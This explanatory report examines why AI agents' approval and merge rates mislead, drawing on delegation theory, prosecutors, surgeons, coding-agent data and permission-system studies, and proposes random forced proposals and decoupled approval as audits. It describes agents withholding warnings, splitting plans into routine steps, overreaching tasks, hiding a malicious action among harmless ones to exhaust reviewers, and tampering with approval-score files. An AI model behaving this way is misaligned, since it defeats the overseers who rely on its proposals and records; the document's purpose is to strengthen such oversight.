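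The gatekeeper can halve this regret by letting the proposer submit both projects and flipping a coin. If it submits only its favorite, she accepts with probability 1/2, and if it submits both, she picks each with probability 1/2. The proposer's favorite has the same chance either way, so it loses nothing by revealing the other project. The gatekeeper's regret is 1/4 in both cases.

Guo and Shmaya show that two proposals are enough to achieve the lowest possible worst-case regret. The proposer submits the project it would have chosen for itself and the one the gatekeeper would like best. But allowing several proposals doesn't reduce the worst-case regret unless the gatekeeper also randomizes. She must sometimes pick the worse project even though the better one has been proposed, which few administrators with a failing database would do.

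An approval rate can also penalize an agent for offering alternatives. If an agent submits two alternatives and the administrator picks one, counting each as a proposal gives the agent a 50% approval rate. A company that wants its agent to reveal alternatives should count the pair as a single proposal.

### When checking a proposal costs money

Armstrong and Vickers, Kleinberg and Kleinberg, and Guo and Shmaya all assume that the gatekeeper can see what a submitted project is worth. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, the proposer can misreport a project's value, and the gatekeeper has to pay to inspect it. She can also inspect projects that the proposer didn't submit, or choose one without inspecting anything.

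The proposer's advice can save the gatekeeper many inspections. Suppose there are 100 possible fixes for a fault, and only one works, which is worth 100. If each inspection costs 5, searching alone would take about 50 inspections and cost about 250, more than the fix is worth. If an agent names the fix that works, she can confirm it with one inspection and keep 95. But if inspecting a fix costs more than any fix is worth, she should skip inspection and either pick the option with the highest average value or do nothing.

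Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that searching without the proposer and inspecting only what the proposer submits can each capture an arbitrarily small fraction of what the best possible rule would achieve. If consulting the proposer is free, the gatekeeper can calculate in advance which method has the higher expected payoff and use that one. This secures at least a third of the best rule's payoff, or half if every inspection costs the same. The guarantee is weaker than Kleinberg and Kleinberg's because the best rule used for comparison also incurs inspection costs.

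Consulting an AI agent takes little time or money, so treating it as free is a reasonable approximation. The effort needed to check the agent's claims varies much more. An administrator can see within minutes whether a restart has fixed a slowdown, but checking a warning about backups may require a full test restore. If administrators rarely check the claims that take the most effort, an agent could exaggerate those with little risk.

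### Assumptions that fail for AI agents

The first assumption that often fails is that the gatekeeper can verify a proposal's value. In *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a guide to this research, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) explain that a proposer may report truthfully if the project's results will expose a lie or damage its reputation. Truthful reporting is less likely when the proposer and gatekeeper interact only once or when verification takes substantial resources. Qi and colleagues reran merged performance fixes from coding agents and found that even approved work may not have the value it seemed to have.

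The gatekeeper may not know the distribution of projects. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that people usually estimate it from historical data. If that history is the agent's own approval record, a threshold based on it reflects what the agent chose to propose. Without any knowledge of the distribution, no rule can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best candidate's value when there is only one proposer. Guo and Shmaya avoid this problem by measuring absolute loss instead of a fraction, with values in a known range.

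Most of these models also assume a given set of candidates, but an AI agent can write new ones to fit the standard, for example by splitting a contentious plan into routine steps or adding trivial proposals. If the agent learned during training to make wrong work look right, a higher threshold may make its proposals more convincing rather than better.

The gatekeeper's commitment to her standard may be the hardest condition to meet. Refusing mediocre proposals gets her better ones only if the agent learns that she will keep refusing. But at three in the morning, an administrator may approve any repair that helps. An agent trained on many such decisions would learn the administrator's lax standard instead of the strict one in the company's policy.

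Competition between proposers can help the gatekeeper. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe work in which several agents each submit a project and only the agent whose project is selected benefits. When the agents draw from similar sets of projects, the gatekeeper's share of the best achievable value can approach 100% as the number of agents grows. Competition would probably help less if the agents were copies of the same AI model, because they may all withhold the same warnings.

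### Japanese prosecutors

Prosecutors decide which cases go to court, so their conviction rate resembles an approval rate. In 1994, Japanese district courts convicted 49,598 of 49,643 defendants, or 99.9%. Most had confessed, but courts also convicted 98.8% of the 3,648 who had not. US federal prosecutors won about 85% of their criminal cases.

*Why Is the Japanese Conviction Rate So High?* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen, 2000) considers whether prosecutors bring only strong cases or judges convict almost anyone who is charged. Either could produce the same conviction rate. Similarly, a careless AI agent has the same approval record as a careful one if the administrator approves everything.

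In 1995, prosecutors charged only 17.5% of the 919,000 people arrested for Criminal Code violations. Each prosecutor had about 700 non-traffic arrests a year to handle, compared with at most 480 for a US state prosecutor. Losing a case could also damage a prosecutor's career. Prosecutors could predict the court's standard fairly well, because judges decided cases without juries and often revealed their views during breaks between sessions.

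The comparison with the United States reverses if convictions are measured as a share of arrests. Japanese courts convicted 99.7% of murder defendants, but prosecutors tried only 43% of the people arrested for murder, so about 43% of those arrested were convicted. In the United States, police arrested 19,000 people for murder in 1994 and courts convicted 12,000, or about 63%. These figures don't show which country made better decisions, since police in one may arrest more innocent people than police in the other.

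Arrest records also can't show whether the people prosecutors released were guilty. In Japan, commissions of 11 randomly chosen citizens provided a limited check by reviewing some decisions not to prosecute. Between 1949 and 1989, they held 77,000 hearings, covering about 0.3% of such decisions. They recommended prosecution in about 7% of the cases they heard, and prosecutors reversed their decision in about a fifth of those.

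To test the rival explanation, Ramseyer and Rasmusen followed the careers of 321 judges who had published criminal opinions in 1976 or 1979. A typical judge who had acquitted someone while sitting alone spent about 1.4 extra years of the next decade in branch offices, which judges regard as the worst postings. In a 1998 draft, they concluded that judges faced "seriously biased incentives" to convict. But in the version published in 2001, they reported that the judges whose careers suffered had acquitted over questions of statutory or constitutional law, often in politically charged cases. The careers of judges who found that prosecutors had charged the wrong person did not suffer in this way.

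This favors the selection explanation for ordinary crimes, though the judges in the study may not have been typical. Acquittals made up 7% of the single-judge opinions in the sample but only 0.09% of all single-judge decisions in 1994. The sample also included only opinions that had been selected for publication.

### Surgeons with public report cards

In December 1990, New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery at each hospital, and it added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These "report cards" adjusted for how ill the patients were, but only using the data the analysts had. A surgeon who saw that a patient was sicker than the data suggested could improve their own figures by declining to operate. Patients, insurers and employers could judge surgeons by these results, although no gatekeeper approved individual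 operations.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They measured how ill patients were before treatment by hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year. By these measures, illness before treatment among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania fell by 3.7% to 5.3% after the report cards began, relative to patients in other states.

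Dranove and colleagues also looked at people admitted with heart attacks, to check whether elderly heart patients in those two states had become healthier. Heart attacks are emergencies, so surgeons have little influence over who arrives at the hospital with one. These patients did not become less ill relative to those in other states. A company could make a similar comparison for a server agent using alerts from a monitoring system the agent doesn't control. If the alerts stayed as serious while the agent's proposals became more routine, a change in the servers' problems would be unlikely to explain the shift.

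Surgeons' accounts support this interpretation. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards. Cardiologists refer patients to these surgeons, and 59% of them said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Part of the change at any one hospital could have come from the report cards helping very ill patients find better hospitals. Dranove and colleagues also found evidence of this. Bypass patients at ordinary hospitals were much less ill than before, but those at teaching hospitals, which may provide better care for difficult cases, were about as ill as before. But moving patients between hospitals can't explain why bypass patients were less ill across both states.

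Death rates after surgery can fall because surgeons improve or because they turn away the sickest patients. Earlier studies of New York found large falls in death rates after bypass surgery and credited the report cards, but they counted only patients who had the operation, so turning away the sickest could also have looked like improvement. Dranove and colleagues instead followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a typical level of about 13%, but the whole increase went to healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

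### Surveillance applications revised before submission

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may monitor suspected spies and terrorists. Its annual statistics have long shown that it approves nearly every application. In 2013, Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that those figures covered only final applications. The government first sent the court a draft, and after hearing concerns from the court's lawyers or a judge, it often revised the application or never formally submitted it.

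Outsiders learned that the court examined drafts because the court described its procedure, which they couldn't have inferred from the approval rate. A secret application that the government drops leaves no public trace, whereas the prosecutors' and surgeons' choices could be traced in arrest and hospital records. A high approval rate could mean that the court reviewed drafts strictly and its objections improved the final versions, or that it demanded little. To tell which, a researcher would need to see the drafts and what changed.

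The same ambiguity arises when an AI agent revises a proposal after an objection. Suppose an agent submits 100 proposals and its administrator sends back 25. The agent revises 20 of those until the administrator approves them, and drops the other 5. The agent's approval rate is 100% (95 of 95) if the company records only final versions, but 75% if it records first submissions.

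## What the approval records of coding agents show

Coding agents leave large public approval records because open-source projects publish the fate of every pull request, and Anthropic has also released figures on permission prompts. Many of the approval rates are high, for which there are four possible explanations:

- **Good proposals.** The agent does good work, which should hold up when someone checks it independently.
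- **Selective proposals.** Someone throws away the weaker work before the gatekeeper sees it, so counting the discarded work should lower the rate.
- **Easy tasks.** The agent gets work that people rarely reject, so its lead should shrink when compared with other agents on the same kind of task.
- **Inattentive reviewers.** People approve without looking closely, so they should also approve work that they ought to reject.

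More than one can be true of the same record.

### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts to run a single action but reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. Anthropic thinks most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but that a rate as high as 97% means many users are approving by reflex.

However, the same contrast could appear even if users read steps and plans equally carefully. Suppose a user agrees with 97% of an agent's steps and rejects any plan containing a step they disagree with. If their opinions of the steps are independent, they will reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>). Users may also reject a sound plan just to change one detail.

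The approval rate is also a poor measure of attention when bad commands are rare. Suppose one prompt in 200 is dangerous and users approve all the others. A user who catches every dangerous command approves 99.5% of prompts. In an Anthropic experiment with planted commands, paid testers caught only 13.6% of them. A user who catches dangerous commands at that rate approves 99.93% of prompts.

The 97% also excludes everything users are no longer asked to approve. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules cover a programming language such as Python, which in practice can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If people write rules mainly for commands they always approve, the remaining prompts should have a lower approval rate than the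 agent's commands as a whole. But a broad rule can let through a command the user would have rejected.

Anthropic has some evidence that manual approval lets harmful actions through. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode, where a classifier checks the actions. The sample included only flagged sessions from accounts that share their data, and users could choose whether to use auto mode at the time, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

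### How much easy tasks explain

Task type strongly affects whether pull requests are approved. Pinna and colleagues found that projects merged 84.0% of chores, such as routine maintenance, but 55.4% of performance work. That 29-point gap is wider than the 16-point gap between the most and least successful agents in their study, Codex and Devin. Devin did better than Codex on test-related pull requests, at 64.7% to 59.6%, despite its lower overall rate.

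The mix of task types doesn't explain every gap between agents' merge rates. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) reports merge rates by task type for 33,549 pull requests from 2025 and earlier. Its figures imply overall rates of about 83% for Codex and 43% for GitHub Copilot's agent. If Codex had received Copilot's mix of task types and kept its own merge rate for each, its overall rate would still have been about 83%. Differences in difficulty within a type could still contribute to the gap, since a "fix" can be a corrected typo or a week's work.

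A changing mix of tasks can also hide improvement. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's merge rate rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, even though new features, which projects merge less often, grew by 9.8 percentage points as a share of its work. This is better evidence of progress than a merge rate that rises while the tasks get easier, but Devin's users may also have learned to give it more suitable tasks.

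### Work that users discard first

Some tools let users discard an agent's work before it becomes a pull request. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* explains that users can review a finished task, then request changes, open a pull request or copy the code into their own files. Until the end of March 2026, using Copilot's cloud agent meant opening a pull request, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Failed tasks could therefore count against Copilot's merge rate, while Codex's might never appear in the public record.

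Codex users can discard work before it becomes a pull request and Copilot users cannot, which could account for a large gap in their merge rates. Willison (2025), in *aavetis/PRarena*, searched GitHub in October 2025 and found that projects had merged 84.2% of 1.9 million Codex pull requests but only 61.5% of 247,000 from Copilot. Copilot's rate would also have been 84.2% (61.5 ÷ 73) if its users had been able to discard 27 of every 100 pull requests in advance, all of them ones that projects did not merge. Nobody has published how many tasks Codex users discard, so the actual effect is unknown. Codex users also remove some successes from the public record when they copy good code directly into their files.

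PRarena, a tracker run by Albert Avetisian, gives two success rates for each agent. One covers all its pull requests, and the other excludes drafts. The second rate is fairer to an agent that opens a draft at the start of every task. But neither can include work that users discarded before opening a pull request.

Users can also choose among several attempts. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex Cloud not able to create automatic PRs*, a user describes generating four variants of one task and having to click to open a pull request for each. If each variant has an independent 50% chance of being good, at least one will be good about 94% of the time. A user who always submits the best one could therefore give the agent a merge rate of about 94%, even though only half its attempts are good. The user does the filtering here, but the approval record looks the same as if the agent had done it.

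GitHub has since given Copilot's users the same choice. Copilot can now work on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and the user can inspect the changes before deciding whether to open a pull request. Copilot's merge rate should therefore rise even if its code gets no better. GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent* says that tasks sent from other products, such as Slack and Jira, still have to create a pull request directly, so the rise should be smaller for customers who assign tasks that way.

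More recent figures are consistent with such a rise but don't prove it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports merge rates of 80.5% for Copilot and 87.1% for Codex, a gap of about 7 points instead of 23. But both agents have changed since 2025, and the two sources count pull requests differently. Comparing the sources is risky, since Google's agent, Jules, had a rate of 78.5% in Willison's count but 43.3% in Amplifying's.

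### Who reviews the pull requests

The person who merges an agent's work is often the person who asked for it. Qi and colleagues found that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually open pull requests from the user's own account. Among merged performance fixes, that user merged 81% of Codex's, 95% of Cursor's and 84% of Claude Code's. Copilot, Devin and Jules use separate bot accounts, and someone else merged their work in every case where the record shows who did.

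Users merged 209 of 306 fixes by their own coding agents within an hour, and 97% of those fast merges have no written comment from a person. In one case, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to save the data for a sound display so that zooming wouldn't recalculate it, but it never set a value it relied on, so the software kept recalculating the data.

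Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 90.6% of all pull requests and 98.2% of Codex's. A Codex user can read the code before opening the pull request, so the lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody looked at it. Amplifying warns that a high merge rate with a low review rate means the agent's work is being merged without another person's approval.

The gap between Codex's and Copilot's merge rates is much smaller among closed pull requests that drew a review or comment from someone other than their creator. Pinna and colleagues included only these, and found that projects merged 77.9% of Codex's and 68.0% of Copilot's. That gap is about 10 points, compared with 40 in Rahman and colleagues' data. Part of the change comes from other differences between the studies, since Rahman and colleagues also counted pull requests that were still open.

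Even with a full review, a merge rate does not measure the agent's work alone. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* Among the merged ones, 79.1% had no visible round of feedback or edits by a reviewer. Reviewers had requested or made changes in only one of Codex's 167 merged pull requests but in 29 of Copilot's 49, so some of Copilot's approved work was partly theirs.

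Rejections are just as hard to interpret. In a sample that Peralta and colleagues drew from 9,799 pull requests, only 35.7% of rejections followed a clear failure by the agent, such as code that didn't work. Another 31.2% had procedural causes, such as a duplicate or an abandoned request, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Projects merged 63% of the 9,799 pull requests. If the sample's shares held for all the rejections, the merge rate would be 71% excluding procedural rejections, or 83% excluding all rejections except clear failures.

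### What a merge says about quality

Qi and colleagues found that projects merged 37% of performance fixes from an agent whose work they had never received, but 70% once they had merged at least 20 of that agent's pull requests. They report an association and do not claim that this history causes the rise. The rise may come from trust, from users learning what the agent does well, or from lenient projects attracting more of its work. Whatever the reason, an agent's approval rate could fall sharply when it moves from familiar projects to new ones, even if its work got no worse.

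The quality of the work also appears to matter. Qi and colleagues gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same agent and project. Without access to the outcomes, the model picked which fix to merge, and its choice matched the actual outcome in 33 pairs. It usually rated the merged fix as easier to read and as adding less unnecessary code. Because each pair shared an agent and project, neither can explain this result.

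Readable code may still not do what it is supposed to do. Of the 30 merged fixes that Qi and colleagues reran, 12 did not work as claimed, and 14 changed how the software behaved on inputs that the software's own tests didn't cover. The researchers also reran 23 rejected fixes that came with a measurement, and only 6 achieved at least half the claimed improvement, or a 1.2-fold improvement if the claim gave no number. They judged the merged fixes by a stricter standard, so the success rates aren't comparable.

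If researchers submit the proposals themselves, users can't filter them first. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR took agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, and put them into private copies of the projects as they had been at the time. Maintainers reviewed the solutions that passed the benchmark's automated tests and would not have merged many of them. Passing tests is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is good enough to merge, and good code alone probably doesn't explain high merge rates elsewhere.

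### Putting a filter before the person

A permission system can also filter an agent's actions before they reach a person. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three such designs in August 2026. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning actions that went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

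One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight of the 18 necessary actions and required the user's approval for the other ten. The third group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Model review first | Own rules first |
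|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions that reached a person | 238 of 238 | 308 of 308 | 199 of 245 |
| Share of those approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Share of all overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Their "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, while their "allow" rules let 15 run automatically.

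The request to read private messages shows how these rules change the approval rate. Of the 23 rule-writers who saw the request, 17 (74%) approved it. Ten others had already chosen "never" for private information and two had chosen "allow", so the assistant read the messages for 19 of all 35 people (54%). The approval rate was 20 points higher because it left out these 12 people, most of whom had refused in advance.

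This filtering explains less than half of the 26-point gap between the groups. If the rule-writers had seen and denied all 46 overreaching actions that their rules decided, they would still have approved 133 of 245 actions, or 54%, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything.

Yan warns against concluding that writing rules caused people to approve more. The rule-writers saw only the actions their own "ask" rules sent them, and the three designs differed in several ways at once. The comparison of approval rates was also exploratory, not a planned main test. The finding on protection is firmer, but only for rule-writers compared with people who reviewed everything. The rule-writers' disadvantage compared with the model-review group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Participants also worked through a simulated day, so nobody risked their own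 money or messages.

A filter can also lower the approval rate. Model review removed eight routine actions, so overreach made up seven of every ten prompts instead of seven of every 18. Yan's figures imply that participants approved about 59% of all prompts with model review and 73% without it. They approved a slightly larger share of the overreach with model review, so a manager who saw only the overall rates might wrongly think that it had made people stricter. A company that switches Claude Code to auto mode would have the same problem comparing approval rates before and after the change.

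### When more prompts make review worse

Sending every action to a person would remove the filter, but it could wear the person out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically. In the model, a guard gives each action a risk score and refers it to a human reviewer if the score is high enough. Referring too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, while referring too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones.

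Let *C* be the number of reviews that a person can do before tiring and *ℓ* the number they have done. The model assumes that the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review. The chance of a catch then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onward.

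Turan combined this formula with risk scores for 125 deliberately difficult actions, such as deployments and disguised commands to delete files. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

| Reviews before tiring | Best share of actions to refer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
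| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, referring every action is less safe than referring about two-thirds of them. A lot of danger gets through even at the best setting, partly because the guard is poor at judging these difficult actions.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25, a guard that refers 88% of harmless actions gives the attacker a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. A guard that refers 26% keeps the chance at zero until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions.

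These results come from a simulation, not a study of human reviewers. Turan chose the fatigue formula without fitting it to anyone's behavior, and says the harm from too many referrals follows directly from that formula. Some such harm is plausible, since Anthropic's testers also caught fewer planted commands later in their sessions, but the best share to refer could be quite different for real people.

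Reviewer fatigue would also inflate the approval record. If one action in ten is dangerous and reviewers approve every safe one, then under Turan's formula a fresh reviewer approves 90% of the actions and an exhausted one approves 98%. The agent could pass the Cloud Security Alliance's 95% threshold because its reviewer was tired.

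## Random forced proposals

An approval record contains no decisions about the candidates that an agent withheld. A company can get these decisions by sending some of the withheld candidates to the gatekeeper. A *forced proposal* is a withheld candidate sent to the gatekeeper because it was picked in a random draw that the agent doesn't control. Because the draw is random, the drawn candidates should resemble the other withheld ones, even in features that nobody recorded.

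For the 200 restarts that looked identical in the log, the reweighted estimate of the approval rate was 98%, but the true rate was 69%. A random draw would have corrected the estimate. The administrator approved 98 of the 100 restarts that the agent submitted. If the draw had also sent them 20 of the 100 that the agent withheld, they would have approved about 8. Each drawn restart stands for five withheld ones, so the estimate would have been (98 + 8 × 5) ÷ 200 = 69%.

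### Running the draw

The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent writes up every candidate in full, with its evidence, and a separate program stores the list.
2. That program picks some of the withheld candidates at random.
3. The gatekeeper sees each one on the usual screen, unmarked and mixed in with the agent's own proposals.
4. The program records the decision, along with the candidate's chance of selection.

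The agent has to write up its candidates before the program draws from them. If it wrote them up after learning which ones the program had picked, it could drop the weak ones or describe them badly.

The proposals should be unmarked because people judge a case differently when they know who chose it. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied recruiters who screened job applications that an algorithm had picked. Recruiters who knew about the algorithm's choice agreed with it 85% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't know. A label such as "the agent decided against this" would probably sway administrators too, most likely toward rejection.

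The company needs only the gatekeeper's decision, so it doesn't have to carry out the action. An agent may have withheld a candidate because it would delete live data, and a distracted administrator might approve it anyway. The program should therefore record any approval, hold the action, and then tell the administrator, who can still confirm the action after reviewing it again, that the proposal was forced.

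Administrators should know in advance that a few approvals will not take effect immediately. Knowing this might make them approve more casually, which is a reason to keep forced proposals to a small share of the total.

Some withheld candidates are alternatives to a proposal the agent submitted. If the agent submits a restart and the draw picks a larger machine for the same fault, showing both would reveal which one was forced. It would also lead the reviewer to compare the two options instead of judging whether the larger machine is a good idea. For a random subset of faults, the program could show the forced alternative first and the agent's choice afterwards, though this would add a short delay.

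### Estimating the approval rate for all candidates

In the example of 1,000 candidates, the server agent submits 600 routine fixes, of which the administrator approves 588, and withholds 300 contentious fixes and 100 warnings. Suppose the program draws 40 of the 400 withheld candidates. On average, the draw contains 30 contentious fixes and 10 warnings, and the administrator approves 18 of the fixes and 3 of the warnings, or 21 in all. Each candidate had a one in ten chance of selection, so 21 approvals represent 210:

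estimated approval rate = (588 + 21 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1,000 = 79.8%

This matches the rate the agent would have had if it had submitted everything. The scaling is essential because simply adding the forced proposals to the record would give a rate of 609 out of 640, or 95.2%, and the agent would still pass the Cloud Security Alliance's 95% threshold.

A different draw of 40 would give a somewhat different answer. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the company can be fairly confident that the true figure is between 74% and 86%. That range is imprecise, but it rules out 95%. Drawing 100 candidates would reduce the standard error to 1.7 points.

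An agent that filters well can have a lower estimated approval rate for all candidates than one that filters badly. Agent A and Agent B had identical approval records, but Agent A withheld only duplicates and misdiagnoses, while Agent B withheld the useful fixes and warnings. If the administrator rejects all 40 of Agent A's forced proposals, Agent A's estimated rate is 58.8%, compared with 79.8% for Agent B.

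Recall, the share of all acceptable candidates that reached the gatekeeper, is a fairer comparison. Agent B's estimated recall is 588 ÷ (588 + 210), or 74%, and Agent A's is 100%. Agent A's zero approvals in 40 draws could be luck, but the administrator would probably not have approved more than about 7% of the candidates Agent A withheld. That is 29 candidates, so Agent A's recall is probably at least 95%. Based on the approval record alone, either agent's recall could have been anywhere from 59.5% to 100%.

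At least one court has ordered this kind of check. In US lawsuits, each side searches its own files for documents relevant to the other side's requests and hands them over, so it could leave out damaging ones. In an antitrust case involving peanut farmers, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) required each side to randomly draw 300 documents from those it had marked relevant and up to 2,500 from those it had rejected. A lawyer who knew the case then judged them all in a single batch, without knowing which group each came from.

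The court's formula for recall scales up the sample in the same way. If a side had rejected 80,000 documents and the lawyer found 100 relevant ones in a sample of 2,500, the side would have missed about 3,200. The court considered recall of 70% to 80% consistent with an adequate search, but it did not treat that figure as decisive, because the parties also had to consider how new and important the missed documents were. The server agent's recall has the same limitation, since it counts a warning about backups and a routine restart equally.

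A random draw also can't show how many of the warnings that the administrator rejects are correct. That takes independent judgment.

### How many draws a company needs

If a class of candidates makes up a share *q* of those withheld, the chance that *n* draws all miss it is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table shows how many draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one example, and how long that would take at 40 draws a month.

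| Share of withheld candidates | Draws needed | Time at 40 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | About a week |
| 5% | 59 | Six weeks |
| 1% | 299 | Seven and a half months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Over six years |

By the same formula, if 300 draws contain no dangerous candidate, the company can be 95% confident that dangerous candidates make up no more than about 1% of those withheld. An agent that withholds 400 candidates a month could still have withheld about 48 dangerous ones in a year. These figures assume a large pool of withheld candidates, and a small pool requires slightly fewer draws.

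The agent may also change during a long sampling period. Cursor's Composer, for example, can change several times a day, so a sample collected over seven months would come from many different versions of it.

The company can learn about important classes faster by drawing them more often. Suppose the program draws 20 of the 100 warnings and 20 of the 300 contentious fixes. Each warning drawn then represents 5, and each fix represents 15. If the administrator approves about 6 of the warnings and 12 of the fixes, the total of estimated approvals is still 30 + 180 = 210, but the administrator has seen twice as many warnings. Someone other than the agent has to sort the candidates into classes, because otherwise the agent could file its warnings under routine maintenance.

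### Random approvals in lending and hiring

At least one lender, Monedo, has approved loans at random to fill the same gap in its data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 1,967 small loans that the online lender approved this way in Spain. Of those borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had accepted in the normal way. A forecast for all applicants based only on normally accepted borrowers would have been far too optimistic.

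The random loans produced about 530 more bad debts than the same number of ordinary loans would have. Monedo had to lend the money to learn whether people would repay it, but a company can learn whether its gatekeeper would approve a forced proposal without carrying it out.

Kozodoi and colleagues also used the random loans to test statistical corrections. They measured how well a scoring model ranked good borrowers above bad ones, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Estimates based only on accepted borrowers were typically off by 0.12, and reweighting did no better. A method that assigned provisional outcomes to rejected applicants, based on their existing credit scores, was off by only 0.01. A good correction may reduce the need for random draws, but the researchers needed a random sample to find out which correction worked.

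In Cowgill's hiring experiment, a large company received about 40,000 applications for a software engineering job, and an algorithm identified about 800 applicants with at least a 10% chance of getting an offer. A coin flip gave half of them an automatic interview, regardless of what human screeners would have decided, and left the other half to the screeners. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment, and the company's database made it look as if a person had chosen every interviewee.

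The coin flip raised the share of these applicants who got an interview by 30 percentage points, and 37% of the additional interviewees passed. In a group of 400, that comes to about 120 extra interviews and 44 applicants who passed but whom the screeners would have turned away. The result doesn't apply to everyone the screeners rejected, because the coin flip covered only applicants the algorithm selected. Cowgill says the company chose the 10% cutoff partly because it could handle only a limited number of extra interviews.

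Companies can also explore without choosing at random. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé-screening algorithm that gives extra credit to applicants whose prospects are uncertain. Using past applications to a large US firm, they estimated that the firm would eventually hire 27% of the applicants this algorithm chose to interview, compared with 32% for an algorithm that didn't explore and 10% for human recruiters. Exploration seems to lower the hiring rate in the short run, but by much less than either algorithm's lead over the recruiters. The estimates come from reweighted records rather than an experiment.

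*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) recommends that lenders limit the cost of exploration by approving only some applicants below the usual cutoff, and none below a second, lower cutoff. The lower cutoff helps a lender avoid its worst risks, but a similar one would weaken an audit of a proposal filter. If the program drew only candidates with at least a 50% predicted chance of approval, it would never draw the server agent's warnings, which have a 30% chance.

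How long a decision-maker should keep exploring depends on how much later rewards count. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, models a decision-maker who learns only from accepted cases. If each success adds 0.2 to the total reward and each failure subtracts 0.8, accepting a case raises the expected immediate reward when its chance of success is above 80%. Early on, it can be worth accepting cases that look slightly worse than that, because the results help with later decisions. If later rewards count for less than immediate ones, the best policy is to stop accepting after enough poor results, so the decision-maker never learns whether those results were bad luck.

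However, Wei proves that when only the long-run average matters, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting. A company that plans to use an agent for years should therefore maintain a low rate of forced proposals instead of stopping after one good month. In Wei's model the chance of success never changes, but an agent's filter can change with every update, which strengthens the case for continuing.

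### Decoupled approval

*Decoupled approval* also separates what an agent does from what people judge, but Uesato, Kumar and colleagues designed it to prevent a different problem, *tampering*, in which an agent interferes with its own feedback (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020). For example, a server agent might edit the file that stores its approval scores.

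Suppose the agent can either make a real repair, which earns an approval score of 1, or edit the file, which earns 0 but adds 10 to the next score. Ordinary training credits the repair with 1 and the edit with 10, so the agent learns to edit the file.

With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, called the *query*. Training uses only the supervisor's answer to the query. If the agent edits the file half the time, it gets the extra 10 points half the time, whichever action it asks about. A query about repairing earns 1 + 5 = 6 on average and a query about editing earns 0 + 5 = 5, so repairing still scores one point higher.

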